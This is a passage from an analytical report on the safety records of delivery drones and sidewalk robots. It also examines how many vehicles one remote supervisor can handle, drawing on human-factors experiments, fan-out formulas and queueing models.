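The earlier estimate for the shared airspace near Dallas used this rule. For Zipline's 135 million miles without an incident, it gives an upper limit of one incident per 45 million miles (72 million km). The true rate could be far lower, but a higher rate would probably have produced at least one incident.

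Zipline's *Safety Facts* reports more than 130 million miles without a serious injury, and estimates that driving the same distance on American roads in 2024 involved more than 600 crashes, nearly 100 injuries and at least one death. The absence of deaths proves little, because if one death was expected, ordinary cars would have had a 37% chance of covering the distance without any. The difference in injuries is much larger, since a clean record puts the upper bound on the expected number at three, compared with nearly 100 for driving.

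However, Zipline compares its *serious* injuries with all road injuries, many of which are minor. It also does not compare the 600 road crashes with the number of its own crashes and parachute landings. Many of the people hurt on the roads are inside the vehicles, while a delivery drone carries nobody. A comparison with the pedestrians and cyclists that delivery cars injure would better measure the risk to people on the ground.

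#### What Zipline counts

Logupdate Africa does not define a "safety incident", and claims about Zipline's safety record cover different kinds of events. When it had flown a little over 70 million miles, Zipline claimed no "serious safety issue". In slides on the website of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations aviation agency, Zipline claims no injuries or deaths in more than 2.3 million flights. The broadest claim, "140M Miles, Zero Incidents", is in the title of *Inside Zipline’s Autonomous System*, a podcast by Sequoia Capital, one of Zipline's investors.

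A single bruise would disprove the claim in the slides but not the one in *Safety Facts*. The drone that parachuted onto a Texas highway in September 2026 disproves neither, because it hurt nobody. Most people would call that a safety incident, but it happened after the July claim and so does not contradict it.

Zipline's staff use the word "incident" more broadly than its publicity does. In an article about safety testing, Zipline uses the heading "The Incident" for an event at a test site in March 2025, when the team deliberately cut power to one part of an aircraft. This was not a commercial flight, so it does not count against the company's commercial record, but the heading suggests that "zero incidents" in publicity means zero incidents above some threshold of harm. The safest reading is that there have been no serious injuries in 130 million commercial miles, which gives an upper bound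 on the rate of one per 43 million miles.

#### What the calculation assumes

A constant rate is the least realistic assumption, because Zipline's flights have changed. Its 135 million miles and 2.5 million deliveries average out to 54 miles (87 km) per delivery, but its recent median flight lasts three minutes and covers less than 6 km. Most of those miles must therefore come from long flights, which Zipline's older fixed-wing aircraft made for years between distribution centres and hospitals. About 70% of its flights are now in the United States, where its newer aircraft hover above people's gardens, and miles cruised over farmland are little evidence of how risky that is.

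Counting deliveries instead of miles partly solves this problem. With no serious injuries in 2.5 million deliveries, the upper bound on the injury rate is one per 830,000 deliveries. At Zipline's proposed ceiling of 65,000 deliveries a day, that would be one serious injury every 13 days in each of the two Arizona areas. If the newer aircraft had made, say, 500,000 of the deliveries, the upper bound based on their record alone would be one every two and a half days. There is no reason to expect injuries at anything like these rates, but the clean record is too short to rule them out.

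The calculation also assumes that accidents are independent, but aircraft that run the same software can fail together. A fleet might fly 100 million miles safely and then lose several drones in one afternoon after a faulty update. Miles flown before a major change to the software or the aircraft are weaker evidence of how safe the fleet is after it.

Finally, the calculation needs a complete count of incidents and a definition, fixed in advance, of what counts as one. Zipline would probably hear about a serious injury, because a hospital, the police or a lawyer would contact it. Minor harm is easier to miss. A company can also choose its wording after it knows what has happened. If it had caused a single serious injury, it might advertise "no deaths" instead of "no serious injuries". The companies in an industry that advertise a clean record will also include some that were lucky, as well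 as the safest ones.

One accident would raise the upper bound on the accident rate only from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, which for Zipline means from one per 45 million miles to one per 28 million. Counts of less serious events would be more informative because those events are more common. For example, if Zipline reported 100 parachute landings over the same distance, regulators would know the rate of such landings to within about 20% and could check whether it was lower for the newer aircraft than for the old.

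## What a remote supervisor can do in time

Even a reliable vehicle sometimes needs a person's help, which is useful only if it arrives in time. In remote driving, the supervisor has to respond repeatedly within a fraction of a second, because the vehicle keeps moving while they steer. Remote advice can take seconds or minutes, since the vehicle has usually stopped or is still flying safely on its planned route. Remote monitoring has no fixed deadline, but the supervisor has to notice a problem and respond before it causes harm.

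### Signal delay and reaction time

Camera images take time to reach the supervisor's screen, and commands take time to travel back. The total depends on the mobile network, the video processing and the distance, and companies seldom publish it. Suppose it is 0.3 seconds and the supervisor needs another second to react. Before a command takes effect, the vehicle travels this far:

| Vehicle | Signal delay only (0.3 s) | Delay and reaction (1.3 s) |
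|---|---|---|
| Sidewalk robot at 1.5 m/s (5.4 km/h) | 0.45 m | 2 m |
| Sidewalk robot at 15 km/h | 1.25 m | 5.4 m |
| Drone at 113 km/h (70 mph) | 9 m | 41 m |

Braking adds to these distances. If the robots brake at 3 metres per second squared, the slower one travels about 2.3 metres between the hazard appearing and coming to a stop, and the faster one travels 8.3 metres. With onboard software that reacts in a tenth of a second, they would stop in about 0.5 and 3.3 metres.

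One second is also optimistic, because an attentive person needs roughly that long to respond to a hazard they already expect. The US Navy's average of 12.5 seconds for a pilot to react to another aircraft is more realistic for an unexpected hazard, and a drone at 113 km/h flies almost 400 metres in that time.

Signal delay matters most in remote driving, because it affects every correction. With a delay of 0.3 seconds, a robot moving at 1.5 m/s is 45 cm past the position the supervisor saw on screen by the time a steering command takes effect. At 15 km/h the gap is 1.25 metres, enough to take a robot off the kerb. Supervisors who don't allow for the delay tend to steer too far, see the result late and then overcorrect. The simplest remedy is to drive slowly. In remote advice, the same delay makes no practical difference to a case that takes three minutes.

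### Sudden hazards and problems that can wait

Serve Robotics designs its robots to predict when a driver is not paying attention and to avoid the car by themselves. Innovation Origins quotes Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, as saying that remote supervisors "can do little to help" with this because cars appear too quickly, given network delays and human reaction times.

A car at 50 km/h covers 18 metres in 1.3 seconds, so one that comes out from behind a parked van 15 metres from the robot reaches it before the supervisor's command does.

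Even this assumes that the supervisor was looking at the right robot. A supervisor who cycles through 20 video feeds, spending one second on each, sees each robot once every 20 seconds. A hazard that appears at a random moment would go unseen for ten seconds on average, during which the car would travel nearly 140 metres.

But Kashani's argument applies only to sudden hazards. A car that comes into view 90 metres away takes 6.5 seconds to arrive at the same speed, so a supervisor who is already watching could cancel the crossing. The collision with the mobility scooter in West Hollywood also developed slowly enough for a person to act. A slow human response also doesn't prove that the software responds well.

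Serve's supervisors mainly handle tasks for which the robot can wait. For example, Innovation Origins reports that the robots stop and request help at police tape and construction sites. Supervisors also assist with street crossings, although they can do little about cars. They probably judge whether the crossing is usable and when the robot should set off, while the software deals with any car that appears afterwards.

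Drone supervisors can also act on hazards that are still minutes away. In the earlier example of a drone and a helicopter approaching each other head-on, a warning at 2,000 metres left 24 seconds before they met. A display that shows the helicopter at 10 km gives the supervisor two minutes, enough to assess its course and stop further launches.

### Staying alert and understanding the scene

*Vigilance*, the ability to keep watching for rare events, declines quickly. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double-length jumps. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Reliable vehicles make the problem worse because they need help less often. If a robot needs help once every two hours, a person who watches only that robot sees about four problems in an eight-hour shift.

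A supervisor can also look at the screen without knowing what is going on. *Situation awareness*, as the engineer Mica Endsley defined it in 1995, has three levels: perceiving what is relevant, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. For instance, a supervisor may see an orange fence, realize that it closes the pavement and expect the robot to look for a way around it on the road. The main recent evidence for drone fleets is *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), which measured all three levels and found that pilots knew less about the condition of individual drones when overseeing ten than when overseeing five.

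People also need time to take over from automation. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, an automated adviser helped people make navigation decisions and then failed. Those who had relied on it most took longer to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well. Psychologists call this being *out of the loop*.

A delivery supervisor on call starts with even less information, because they haven't watched the trip. They have to work out where the robot is, which way it is facing, what it was trying to do and whether anyone is behind it. If that takes 20 seconds, cutting the signal delay from 0.3 to 0.1 seconds saves 1% of the time. The company would save more time by showing the supervisor a map and the last few seconds of video as soon as the request arrives.

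*Attune* (Zhou, Hong and Porfirio, 2026) describes continuous watching and responding to alerts as the two usual ways to supervise a robot fleet. Vigilance declines during continuous watching, while a supervisor called in by an alert does not yet know the scene. Zhou and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they watched videos of two robots. The participants shared some patterns of attention but differed in others, so the best screen layout for one supervisor may distract another.

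### Wing's pilots and their simulated drones

The most direct experiment on drone delivery is *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024), from Oregon State University and Wing. Wing's own pilots supervised simulated deliveries over an area of about 60 by 32 km around Dallas and Fort Worth. NASA helped fund the work. Wing also provided the simulator and training facility, and it has a commercial interest in showing that one person can supervise many drones.

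Seven pilots took part, but the researchers excluded one because the simulator had the wrong settings. The other six were men aged 28 to 45 who had supervised drones for an average of 3.2 years. Each completed two one-hour sessions on the same day. In the first session, three pilots supervised ten launch sites and three supervised 24, with about 30 drones in flight in either case. In the second session, all six supervised 24 sites and many more drones.

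| | First session, 10 sites | First session, 24 sites | Second session, 24 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Drones in the fleet | 120 | 446 | 446 |
| Average number in flight | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Highest number in flight | 33 | 32 | 96 |
| Workload measured by sensors (0–100) | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload in pilots' own ratings (rescaled) | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Correct answers about the situation | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

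The average of 76 drones combines about 90 in the first week of the experiment with about 62 in the second. The researchers could not explain the difference.

Each session had six ten-minute blocks. Three were routine, one involved an approaching crewed aircraft, and another involved two. The pilots had to keep track of these aircraft, but the researchers designed the encounters so that the pilots wouldn't need to pause deliveries. In the last block the weather turned bad, and the pilots were supposed to pause all deliveries.

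#### Workload

The sensors recorded the pilots' heart rate, breathing, eye movements, voice and forearm muscle activity, and an algorithm turned these signals into a workload score. A score below 20 meant a pilot had too little to do, and a score of 60 or more meant overload. The average score was almost the same in every condition, and the pilots never came close to overload. A computer model of the job had predicted averages of 78 for the smaller number of drones and 92 for the larger, even though it assumed that each extra drone added less work than the one before. The researchers attribute these high predictions to the modelling tool's limits, and had expected the pilots' real scores to be substantially lower.

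The pilots' eye movements suggest why the number of drones mattered so little. With the larger fleet, 54% of their fixations, or pauses of the gaze, were on the display of crewed aircraft and only 19% on the display of Wing's drones. Wing says its individual flights need no human interaction. A pilot can essentially only pause launches or order drones to land immediately, and the experiment left out the landing order, so an extra drone gave the pilots almost nothing extra to do.

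They were busier when an aircraft approached, using the displays and reference materials an average of 53 times in ten minutes, compared with 37 in a routine block, mostly to look up details of crewed aircraft. Much of this activity went into understanding a new situation. One approaching aircraft raised their measured workload slightly, by a similar amount whether they had few drones or many. Two approaching aircraft did not raise it overall, although it rose a little towards the end of that block with the larger fleet.

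#### Awareness

The awareness scores overstate how aware the pilots were. In each session the pilots answered 18 questions. Six were about which aircraft was behaving most erratically, and when none posed a threat, the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display. The other 12 were about whether the pilot expected to change the system's status, or expected its operability to change, within the next few minutes. The right answer to these was nearly always no. A pilot who named any aircraft on the display for the six questions and answered no to the other 12 would have got at least 14 of the 18 right, or 78%.

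The weather questions were a harder test, because "no" was correct only if the pilot had already noticed the change and paused deliveries. In the first session, four of the six pilots had not done so more than two minutes after the update, and three still had not after more than five minutes. The pilots got seven of that session's 12 weather questions wrong. In the second session, only one pilot was still wrong after five minutes.

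Declining vigilance could explain the slow responses. The weather changed after about 50 minutes of watching, and workload had fallen over the hour. In the group with 24 sites, it fell from 34 in the first routine block to 25 in the last, not far above the threshold for having too little to do. The display probably contributed too. The researchers could not manipulate Wing's usual weather tools, so they showed the weather as a few lines of coded text on a slide. They also did not tell the first two pilots when to expect an update. An audible alert, or software that paused launches automatically in high winds, might have eliminated the problem.

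### Whether the ratio drives performance

Adams and colleagues argue that when drones are highly automated, the number per pilot is probably not the main influence on the pilot's performance. They expect the pilot's tasks, and their mental and visual demands, to be better predictors. In their summary, they write that the results "debunk the traditional theory" that more drones make pilots perform worse.

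The best evidence for this is that workload hardly changed when the number of drones in flight rose by a factor of about 2.6. The team later modeled the workload of the same job in a conference paper, *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025). According to its abstract, the number of aircraft had a small effect on workload, and other visual and mental demands seemed to explain the changes.

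In another experiment by the group, described in Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (2025), certified pilots each supervised four large simulated firefighting aircraft while listening to radio traffic and answering the person coordinating the drones. They managed all four, but performed worse when other aircraft entered the area, especially when two arrived at once from distant places. Supervising four aircraft with a busy radio can evidently be harder than supervising 76 drones that need no individual attention.

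However, the Wing experiment cannot separate the effect of more drones from the effect of practice, because every pilot had the larger number second. Many of them said the first session felt more demanding because they did not know what to expect. In the second, they used the displays and reference materials 22% less, and only 3% of those uses involved looking at the manual or asking a question, down from 18%. If practice had reduced workload by five points and the extra drones had added five, the averages would have been the same. Giving half the pilots the larger number first could have separated the two effects.

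Six pilots are also too few to rule out a modest effect. But a very large effect would probably have shown up, since the scores stayed about 30 points below the overload threshold.

The more important limitation is that no drone needed individual help. If each drone had needed two minutes of a pilot's time for every ten hours it flew, that would have meant about six minutes of work an hour with 29 drones in the air and about 15 with 76, so the number of drones would have mattered a great deal. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) reports that the workload of one team's only supervisor increased substantially as its fleet of underground robots grew in size and complexity, although small improvements to the controls then reduced it drastically.

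The claim is therefore convincing for Wing's routine operations, where most of the work comes from the airspace and the weather, but much weaker for sidewalk robots, which stop and signal for help one at a time.

The researchers planned a second phase to vary factors they expected to affect performance, including the size of the area and how varied its geography is. Oregon State University's *Aiming for Safer Skies through UAS research* (2025) describes the first experiment but does not mention a second, and no results seem to have come out since. A second phase would be most useful if it also included drones that fail or need a decision.

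### One commander and 100 robots

An experiment at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, used many more vehicles in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, answer their title's question with an unqualified yes. Julie Adams, the first author, also led the Wing experiment. A commander wearing a virtual-reality headset sent drones and small ground robots around a mock town to gather information and find targets. On the main days of data collection, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones, which the commander controlled in the same way.

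The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds with an earlier version of the method they later used at Wing. Only 3.2% of the 12,181 estimates were above the overload threshold, or about 32 minutes in 17 hours. The commanders crossed the threshold often, so much of this time probably came in short bursts.

These figures are less precise than they look. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. Visual work is a large part of this kind of job, and an average does not show when it was most demanding. The sound meter also failed during every shift.

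The two commanders were far from typical users, because both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Other people helped them run the swarm by swapping batteries, watching the vehicles for safety and looking after the software that passed on the commanders' orders.

The commander usually gave an order such as "survey this building", and software could choose suitable vehicles and plan their routes, so one order could keep many robots busy. A delivery supervisor can similarly pause all launches before a storm or close a street to every robot in the area. But a group order doesn't help when 20 robots are stuck in 20 different streets. The trials show that one trained person can direct a large fleet towards shared goals, but they give little idea of how many separate requests for help that person could answer.

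### Fifteen drones that need attention

*FleetScape* tests something closer to the situation in which vehicles need individual help. Xu and colleagues asked six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, to supervise simulated drones inspecting five buildings. The pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that showed a three-dimensional model of the district. They could leave a drone to its software, change its route or fly it by hand. Each pilot had seven minutes with each of three fleet sizes, and the researchers varied the order.

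The researchers froze the simulation three times in each session, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening. The questions covered the progress of the inspection and details about the drones, such as how many had stopped and why.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of the drones' condition (0–1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of the inspection's progress (0–1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
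| Workload in pilots' ratings (1–10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Overseeing ten drones seems to have strained these pilots more than overseeing 76 strained Wing's pilots. The most likely reason is that *FleetScape*'s drones occasionally lost their satellite position, and these failures increased in proportion to fleet size. One pilot described taking manual control of a drone that had lost its position, flying it to a more open space, and then returning it to automatic control.

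Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise five to ten drones while staying aware of the situation. Based on their own data, however, ten seems too many, at least for safety. Pilots' awareness of the drones' condition fell by about a quarter as the number of drones rose from five to ten, then hardly changed above ten. Most of the professional pilots considered five drones realistic for actual flights.

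The lower output per drone with 15 drones is weaker evidence of overload, because the drones may have been running out of places to inspect. They covered about 480 of the buildings' 532 inspection points, or 32.1 per drone.

The experiment cannot set a limit for delivery companies because it had only six pilots, with large differences between them, and its sessions lasted seven minutes. It is most relevant to fleets whose drones often lose their position or need manual help, and least relevant to fleets like Wing's.

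The way the pilots adapted may apply more widely. With five drones, they changed routes to finish the inspection sooner. With 15, most left the routes to the software and responded to alerts. One described repeatedly running through a mental checklist of progress, collision warnings and batteries. Several wanted to plan more before take-off or to control drones in groups, which would leave fewer things to check during the flight.

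### How experience changes the decision to step in

Supervisors also differ in how soon they step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, tested this with 27 staff and doctoral students from CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and Monash University. Eleven were novices, 11 had some knowledge of AI and robotics, and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same recording of a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels and eventually getting stuck in each. They could step in once per tunnel by setting a waypoint for the robot to drive to.

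The novices intervened significantly earlier than the other two groups, reacting to clear signs of trouble such as the robot stalling or coming close to a wall. The more experienced people gave the robot longer to solve the problem and intervened closer to the moment it was actually stuck, which the researchers defined as ten seconds after it reached the point of failure. The statistical analysis seems to treat each person's four decisions as if they came from four different people, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is.

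A delivery company's intervention rate therefore depends partly on who is on duty. Suppose a robot hesitates ten times in a shift and would free itself within 20 seconds six of those times. A supervisor who waits 20 seconds before stepping in intervenes four times, while one who always steps in after five seconds does so ten times. The company could record fewer interventions as its staff gained experience, even if the robots had not improved.

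The difference should be smaller in a fleet where supervisors respond only to alerts, because the software decides when to ask for help. The experiment also involved just one robot, which its supervisor watched throughout. A person supervising 20 robots would miss most of the hesitations and have less time to step in early.

Patience is not always better, either. On a road crossing, the novice's early intervention may be the right one.

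## How the number of vehicles per supervisor is calculated

A company that knows how often its vehicles need help and how long each request takes can estimate how many supervisors it needs. The simplest method divides one supervisor's time among the vehicles. Better methods treat the requests as a queue, because vehicles sometimes have to wait even when supervisors have spare time on average.

### Fan-out

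Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can control at once the *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. The *neglect time* (NT) is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops paying attention to it. The *interaction time* (IT) is how long the person then needs to get it working again, which for a delivery robot is roughly the handling time. The fan-out is

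$$\text{FO} = \frac{\text{NT}}{\text{IT}} + 1$$

The 1 stands for the robot the person is helping at that moment. A robot that a person steers all the time has a neglect time of almost zero, so its fan-out is 1. A robot that runs alone for 29 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 30.

At a ratio of 30:1, the robots need 30 minutes of help every half hour, so the supervisor has no spare time and can keep up only if exactly one request arrives each minute. If the 29 minutes between requests and the one minute of help are only averages and requests come at random, the mean wait for help is nearly four minutes. The supervisor is still idle about 12% of the time, because sometimes no robot is stuck, and cannot use that time to work ahead on later requests.

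Neglect time is also hard to measure. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random points in a maze and timed how long they ran before they stopped making progress. This overestimated how long people left robots alone, because people redirected a robot early when they saw it heading for a dead end and gave it short, easy goals if they did not trust it. Olsen and Wood therefore switched to measuring the time from one command until the robot either stopped or received another.

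They then had groups of eight people race to search mazes on a screen, with 18 robots available to each person. The robots differed in what they did at an obstacle, and the average number that a person kept moving depended on both the robots and the maze:

| What the robot does at an obstacle | 35% of the maze blocked | 22% of the maze blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and carries on | 2.9 | 3.4 |
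| Plans a way around | 5.1 | 9.1 |

The same planning robots had almost twice the fan-out in the emptier maze, so a ratio that works in a quiet suburb may be too high for a crowded city centre. The simulated robots also never crashed, which probably made people more willing to leave them alone than they would be with real robots.

Speed reduces fan-out, because a faster robot reaches its next obstacle sooner. When Olsen and Wood made the bouncing robots five times as fast, the fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6. A company could therefore increase fan-out by slowing its robots, as Olsen and Goodrich point out, but it would make fewer deliveries.

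The formula treats interaction time as fixed, although it tends to grow with the fleet. Olsen and Goodrich divide interaction time into choosing which robot to help, understanding that robot's situation, planning a solution and giving the command. The first two steps take longer with more robots. Software can choose the robot, but the supervisor may then need more time to work out why it chose that one.

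Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, argues that older fan-out models are too optimistic because neglect time mixes up what a robot can do with how a person divides their attention. A model that separated the two predicted fan-out more accurately in three experiments. For a delivery company, this means better software raises the number of vehicles per supervisor only if supervisors also stop checking robots that no longer need it.

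### Time lost while vehicles wait

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time (WT) to the formula:

$$\text{FO} = \frac{\text{NT}}{\text{IT} + \text{WT}} + 1$$

A vehicle may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. If the robot in the example waits one minute each time, the fan-out falls from 30 to 15.5.

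This correction counts waiting as if it used up the supervisor's time. That is reasonable when nobody has noticed that a robot is waiting, because the supervisor is then doing nothing useful for it. But when a robot is in a queue, the supervisor is doing useful work elsewhere. At 15:1 the supervisor would be busy only about half the time, so the corrected figure is closer to the ratio that keeps waits to about a minute than to the maximum number of robots one person can handle. Cummings and Mitchell present the figure as an upper limit, not a prediction.

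In a test of the idea, 12 people each supervised four simulated military drones in two 30-minute sessions. They had to keep the drones on schedule, reroute them when threats appeared and answer questions from a commander. Three people used each of four versions of the software, which ranged from a plain table of times to a system that carried out attacks by itself unless the person vetoed them within 30 seconds.

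Most of the waiting happened because the person had not noticed a problem. These waits averaged 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for waits in the queue. Including all the waits cut the predicted number of drones per person by 36% with the most automated version and by up to 67% with the others. People struggled most with a version that suggested schedule improvements, because they concentrated on perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones.

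The percentages are rough because each version had only three participants. They also come from a job in which people had to spot many of the problems themselves. A delivery robot that sends an alert whenever it stops should avoid most of the unnoticed waiting, except when its software doesn't recognize that anything is wrong.

Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each robot needs two minutes of help an hour, a 70% limit would reduce the theoretical maximum from 30 robots per supervisor to 21, before any allowance for waits.

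### A queue with several supervisors

Larger fleets have a team of supervisors, and a request can go to whoever is free. Call centres face the same staffing problem and have long used the Erlang C formula. *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (Goodall, 2024) describes how the formula applies to remote help for driverless cars.

The calculation starts with the *request rate* $\lambda$, which is the number of requests per hour from the whole fleet, and the average handling time $h$. Multiplying them gives the *load*, $A = \lambda h$, which is the average number of supervisors who are busy. The number of supervisors $N$ has to be greater than $A$, or the queue keeps growing. The probability that a request has to wait is

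$$C = \frac{\dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\frac{A^k}{k!} + \dfrac{A^N}{N!}\cdot\dfrac{N}{N-A}}$$

and the mean wait, counting requests that get an immediate answer as zero, is

$$W = \frac{C\,h}{N-A}$$

Suppose 100 robots each send two requests an hour, and each request takes one minute. The fleet sends 200 requests an hour, so the load is 200 × 1/60, or 3.33. Three supervisors could never keep up. For five supervisors, the calculation goes as follows:

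1. The sum in the denominator is 1 + 3.33 + 5.56 + 6.17 + 5.14 = 21.21.
2. The other term is 3.43 × 5/1.67 = 10.29.
3. The probability of waiting is 10.29/(21.21 + 10.29) = 0.327.
4. The mean wait is 0.327 × 60/1.67, or about 12 seconds.

The same steps for four and six supervisors give these results:

| | 4 supervisors | 5 supervisors | 6 supervisors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision ratio | 25:1 | 20:1 | 17:1 |
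| Share of time each supervisor is busy | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| Requests that have to wait | 66% | 33% | 15% |
| Mean wait | 59 seconds | 12 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Waits of over 1 minute, per hour | 68 | 12 | 2 |
| Waits of over 3 minutes | 18 an hour | 1 every 2 hours | 1 every 100 hours |

Four supervisors have enough time for all the work, but adding a fifth reduces the mean wait by 80%. Each of the five is then busy just under 70% of the time. Waits rise steeply as a team approaches full load, which *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) describes as a central insight of queueing research.

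The results are accurate only if the assumed rate of help requests is accurate. Goodall reports an estimate that 19,072 people working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, where about 12 million vehicles are on the road at any moment. It assumes that a car needs five minutes of help once every 397 hours, the rate at which Waymo's test cars disengaged their automated driving in California in 2018. Disengagements during tests are not the same as requests for remote help. *A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) reports that Cruise, a driverless taxi company, had one remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles in San Francisco. At an average speed of 12 miles an hour, that is roughly 1,000 to 2,000 times as often as the estimate assumes.

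### Why the longest waits matter more than the mean

A mean wait of 12 seconds sounds harmless, but no typical robot waits 12 seconds. With five supervisors, two-thirds of requests get an immediate answer and the rest wait 36 seconds on average. The probability that a wait exceeds a time $t$ is

$$P(\text{wait} > t) = C\,e^{-(N-A)\,t/h}$$

For one minute this gives about 6%, or 12 of the 200 requests in an hour.

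When a robot stops on a crossing, the danger depends on how long that robot waits, so a quick answer to another robot does not reduce it. A company should set a target such as "no more than one wait in 100 exceeds a minute", based on how long its robots can safely wait in the places where they tend to stop. Six supervisors come close to meeting that target, but five do not.

The apparent value of an extra supervisor also depends on the target. Adding a sixth supervisor reduces the mean wait by about eight seconds per request, which hardly justifies a salary. The addition looks more worthwhile if the target is to limit waits of over three minutes, because it makes them more than 40 times rarer.

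These figures assume that supervisors answer requests in the order they arrive. A company can instead answer the robots in the most danger first. With five supervisors, if one request in ten is urgent and goes to the front of the queue, the mean wait for urgent requests falls from 12 seconds to about four, and the other robots wait only about a second longer.

### Pooling

The same ratio produces very different waits in small and large fleets. Suppose the company divides its 100 robots into five groups of 20 and gives each supervisor one group. The ratio is still 20:1 and each supervisor is still busy about two-thirds of the time. But the mean wait rises from 12 seconds to about 120, because one supervisor may have three robots waiting while another is idle.

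The 120-second estimate is somewhat too high because the standard formula assumes that requests arrive at the same rate however many robots are already stuck. In a group of 20, a few stuck robots noticeably reduce the number that can send a new request. If waiting robots send no new requests, the mean wait is about 80 seconds. The same correction reduces the pooled fleet's wait only from 12 seconds to 10, so pooling still cuts waits by about seven-eighths.

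Baemin's service in Seoul, with a little over 20 robots around one store, is about the size of one of these groups. The company reports that the robots drive 99.2% of their distance autonomously, which is consistent with about 1.3 to 13.3 interventions per hour if each takes three minutes. With a single supervisor, the standard formula gives a mean wait of 13 seconds at the lower rate and six minutes at the higher one. Six-minute waits would be hard to fit into an average delivery time of 25 minutes, so the rate is probably nearer the lower end, unless a second supervisor helps at busy times.

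Pooling supervisors across a larger fleet can also raise the ratio. According to the *square-root staffing rule*, which Halfin and Whitt established in 1981, the number of spare supervisors needs to grow only with the square root of the load. The 100 robots need 3.33 supervisors for the work, so a team of five has 1.67 to spare. With 1,000 robots, the work requires 33.3 supervisors, ten times as many, but the spare capacity needs to grow only to about 5.3. The company would need 39 supervisors, a ratio of nearly 26:1, and waits would be shorter than in the smaller fleet.

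Each of the 39 supervisors, however, would be busy 85% of the time. If people can sustain at most 70%, the ratio in this example cannot exceed 21:1 for a fleet of any size. Pooling therefore raises the ratio mainly for small fleets. In large fleets, pooling keeps waits short, but only better vehicles or shorter handling times can raise the ratio further.

Pooling works only if any supervisor can help any vehicle. A supervisor unfamiliar with a district may take longer to understand a scene there, and the rules for robots differ between cities. Hickert and colleagues chose three neighbouring Californian counties for their study partly because similar traffic laws, driving habits and signal delays would make it easier to share supervisors. They found that one team for all three counties needed fewer people than three separate teams, and that this saving grew as they required greater reliability.

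### Trucks with remote drivers

*An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (Madadi, Nadi and colleagues, 2023) simulates trucks queuing for remote drivers, who drive them for the whole of every trip. It uses a model of freight traffic in the Dutch province of South Holland, calibrated with data from real trucks. It assumes that 1% of the day's tours use remote driving, which gives 1,244 tours with 5,326 trips between stops.

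When a truck was ready to leave a stop, it requested a driver. If nobody was free, it joined a first-come, first-served queue. The driver took up to three minutes to take over, drove to the next stop and was then free for another truck. Drivers had to rest for 45 minutes after 4.5 hours of driving, or take shorter breaks instead. The study covered 360 combinations of staffing, takeover times and working hours, each run five times.

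They give their results as drivers per truck, which convert to these supervision ratios:

| Drivers per truck | Supervision ratio | Working hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.7:1 | 9 hours | Almost no waiting or delay |
| 0.5 | 2:1 | 9 hours | Average waits of 4 to 10 minutes, over 90% of tours finished on time |
| 0.3 | 3.3:1 | 9 hours | Average wait of 85 minutes for each truck that had to queue |
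| 0.3 | 3.3:1 | 24 hours | Average waits of 4 to 12 minutes |

The entire saving comes from the time that trucks spend loading and unloading. An average tour lasted 7.4 hours and included about 3.7 hours of driving, so the fan-out formula gives almost exactly 2:1. The 24-hour case has a higher ratio, 3.3:1, partly because it counts all the trucks that ran during the day, even though they were not all on the road at the same time. It therefore overstates the number of trucks that each driver could serve at once.

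These ratios would apply to a fleet like Coco's when people still drove its robots throughout each trip. A driver could switch to another robot while the first waited at a restaurant or a customer's door, but the share of time each robot needed driving largely limited how many one person could serve. The ratios are of little use for robots that drive themselves, but the pattern of waits still applies. Over a nine-hour day, raising the ratio from 2:1 to 3.3:1 lengthened waits from minutes to more than an hour because the drivers could no longer keep up.

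### Supervising 1,097 motorway merges

Hickert and colleagues studied a service in which people supervise automated cars only at dangerous moments. The researchers used traffic counts from road sensors to simulate all 1,097 interstate merges in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties over the 24 hours of Wednesday 1 August 2018. They assumed that 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles drove themselves.

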